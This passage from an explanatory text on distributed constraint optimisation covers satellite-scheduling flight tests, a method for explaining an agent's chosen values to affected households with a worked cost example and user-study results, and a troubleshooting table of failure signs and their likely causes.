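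The 2027 flight tests will probably be smaller than the simulation by Zilberstein and colleagues, because JPL's schedule has only about 20 satellites ready by the end of that year. In flight, unlike in the simulation, operators may cancel an observation for a more important customer, and clouds or faults may spoil it. FAME's scheduler is supposed to detect these failures and send out a replacement request, so the share of requests that satellites eventually fulfil will be more informative than the quality of the first schedule.

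On the ground, the live run of I-EPOS described earlier tested the software but not the residents.

### Explaining the result to the people affected

A resident whose washing machine has to run late may want to know why. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) developed a way for agents to answer questions like "Why this value and not that one?" The agent compares the cost of the current values with the cost of the alternative, assuming that agents outside the question keep their current values. An explanation is valid if the current values cost no more than the alternative.

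Suppose A and B are in the later hour and A asks why it can't use the earlier one. With the pairwise tables, sharing the later hour with B costs 18, and A's discomfort adds 1, for a total of 19. Sharing the earlier hour with C, D and E would cost 12 each, or 36 in total. A full explanation lists all these costs. A shorter one lists the alternative's largest costs only until their sum reaches 19. Here C and D are enough, because their costs add up to 24.

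If a joint choice is $k$-optimal, any question about $k$ or fewer variables has a valid explanation, because changing only those variables can't lower the total cost. A question with no valid explanation therefore reveals a better joint choice. When A, C and D are in the earlier hour at a total cost of 2, any household that asks only about itself gets a valid explanation. But if A asks why it didn't swap hours with E, no valid explanation exists, because the swap would lower the total cost to 1.

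The researchers tested this on meeting-scheduling problems with ten agents. When the joint choice was only 1-optimal, every question about one variable had a valid explanation. Of the questions about three to nine variables that proposed the best available alternative, between 78% and 86% had a valid explanation. Questions that proposed random alternatives always had one, so an operator using questions to test quality should ask about good alternatives. The method could also handle problems with 50 agents, but the researchers had no optimal solutions for comparison from 20 agents upwards.

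They also showed 130 people explanations of a meeting schedule, and excluded three who failed attention checks. In one group, 64% found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier to understand than one based on three. In the other group, 81% preferred an explanation based on two people's preferences to one based on four. Participants only said which explanation they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether they would accept an inconvenient meeting time. Finding the shortest explanation also takes the agents longer than listing every cost.

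These explanations have two drawbacks for households. They reveal other people's costs, and they justify a choice by its total cost, which may not satisfy somebody who thinks the burden is unfair.

### Signs of failure and their likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The cost jumps back and forth between the same few values | Too many agents move at once, or cost summaries are going round a cycle | Lower $p$ in DSA; add damping and splitting to Max-Sum |
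| The cost stops falling well above the lower bound | A local minimum, or a loose bound | Allow pair moves, restart from other choices, and find the exact optimum of a smaller version |
| Random choices do about as well as the algorithm | The test is too easy, or the settings are poor | Test with less spare capacity; retune |
| A centralised solver does much better | The way of splitting the problem rules out good choices | Use larger groups, or let several groups handle the same task |
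| The cost rises during a run of MGM | Late messages, or an error in the code | Number the messages and wait for missing ones |
| The algorithm needs few rounds but takes a long time | Agents are waiting for slow neighbours | Count exchanges, and test with realistic delays |
| Results differ greatly between runs | The outcome depends on the starting choice or on positions in the tree | Run it several times and keep the best result |
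| The total breaks a physical limit | The model treats a hard limit as a soft cost | Forbid the combinations that break it |
| Agents can't carry out the tasks they receive | The shared problem leaves out their private limits | Send failures back as prices |
| One agent always reports no possible gain | It already has its best value, or it is misreporting | Check its reports against its past behaviour |
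| The shared cost is low but people override their plans | The discomfort figures don't match what people mind | Ask them again, and offer more varied plans |
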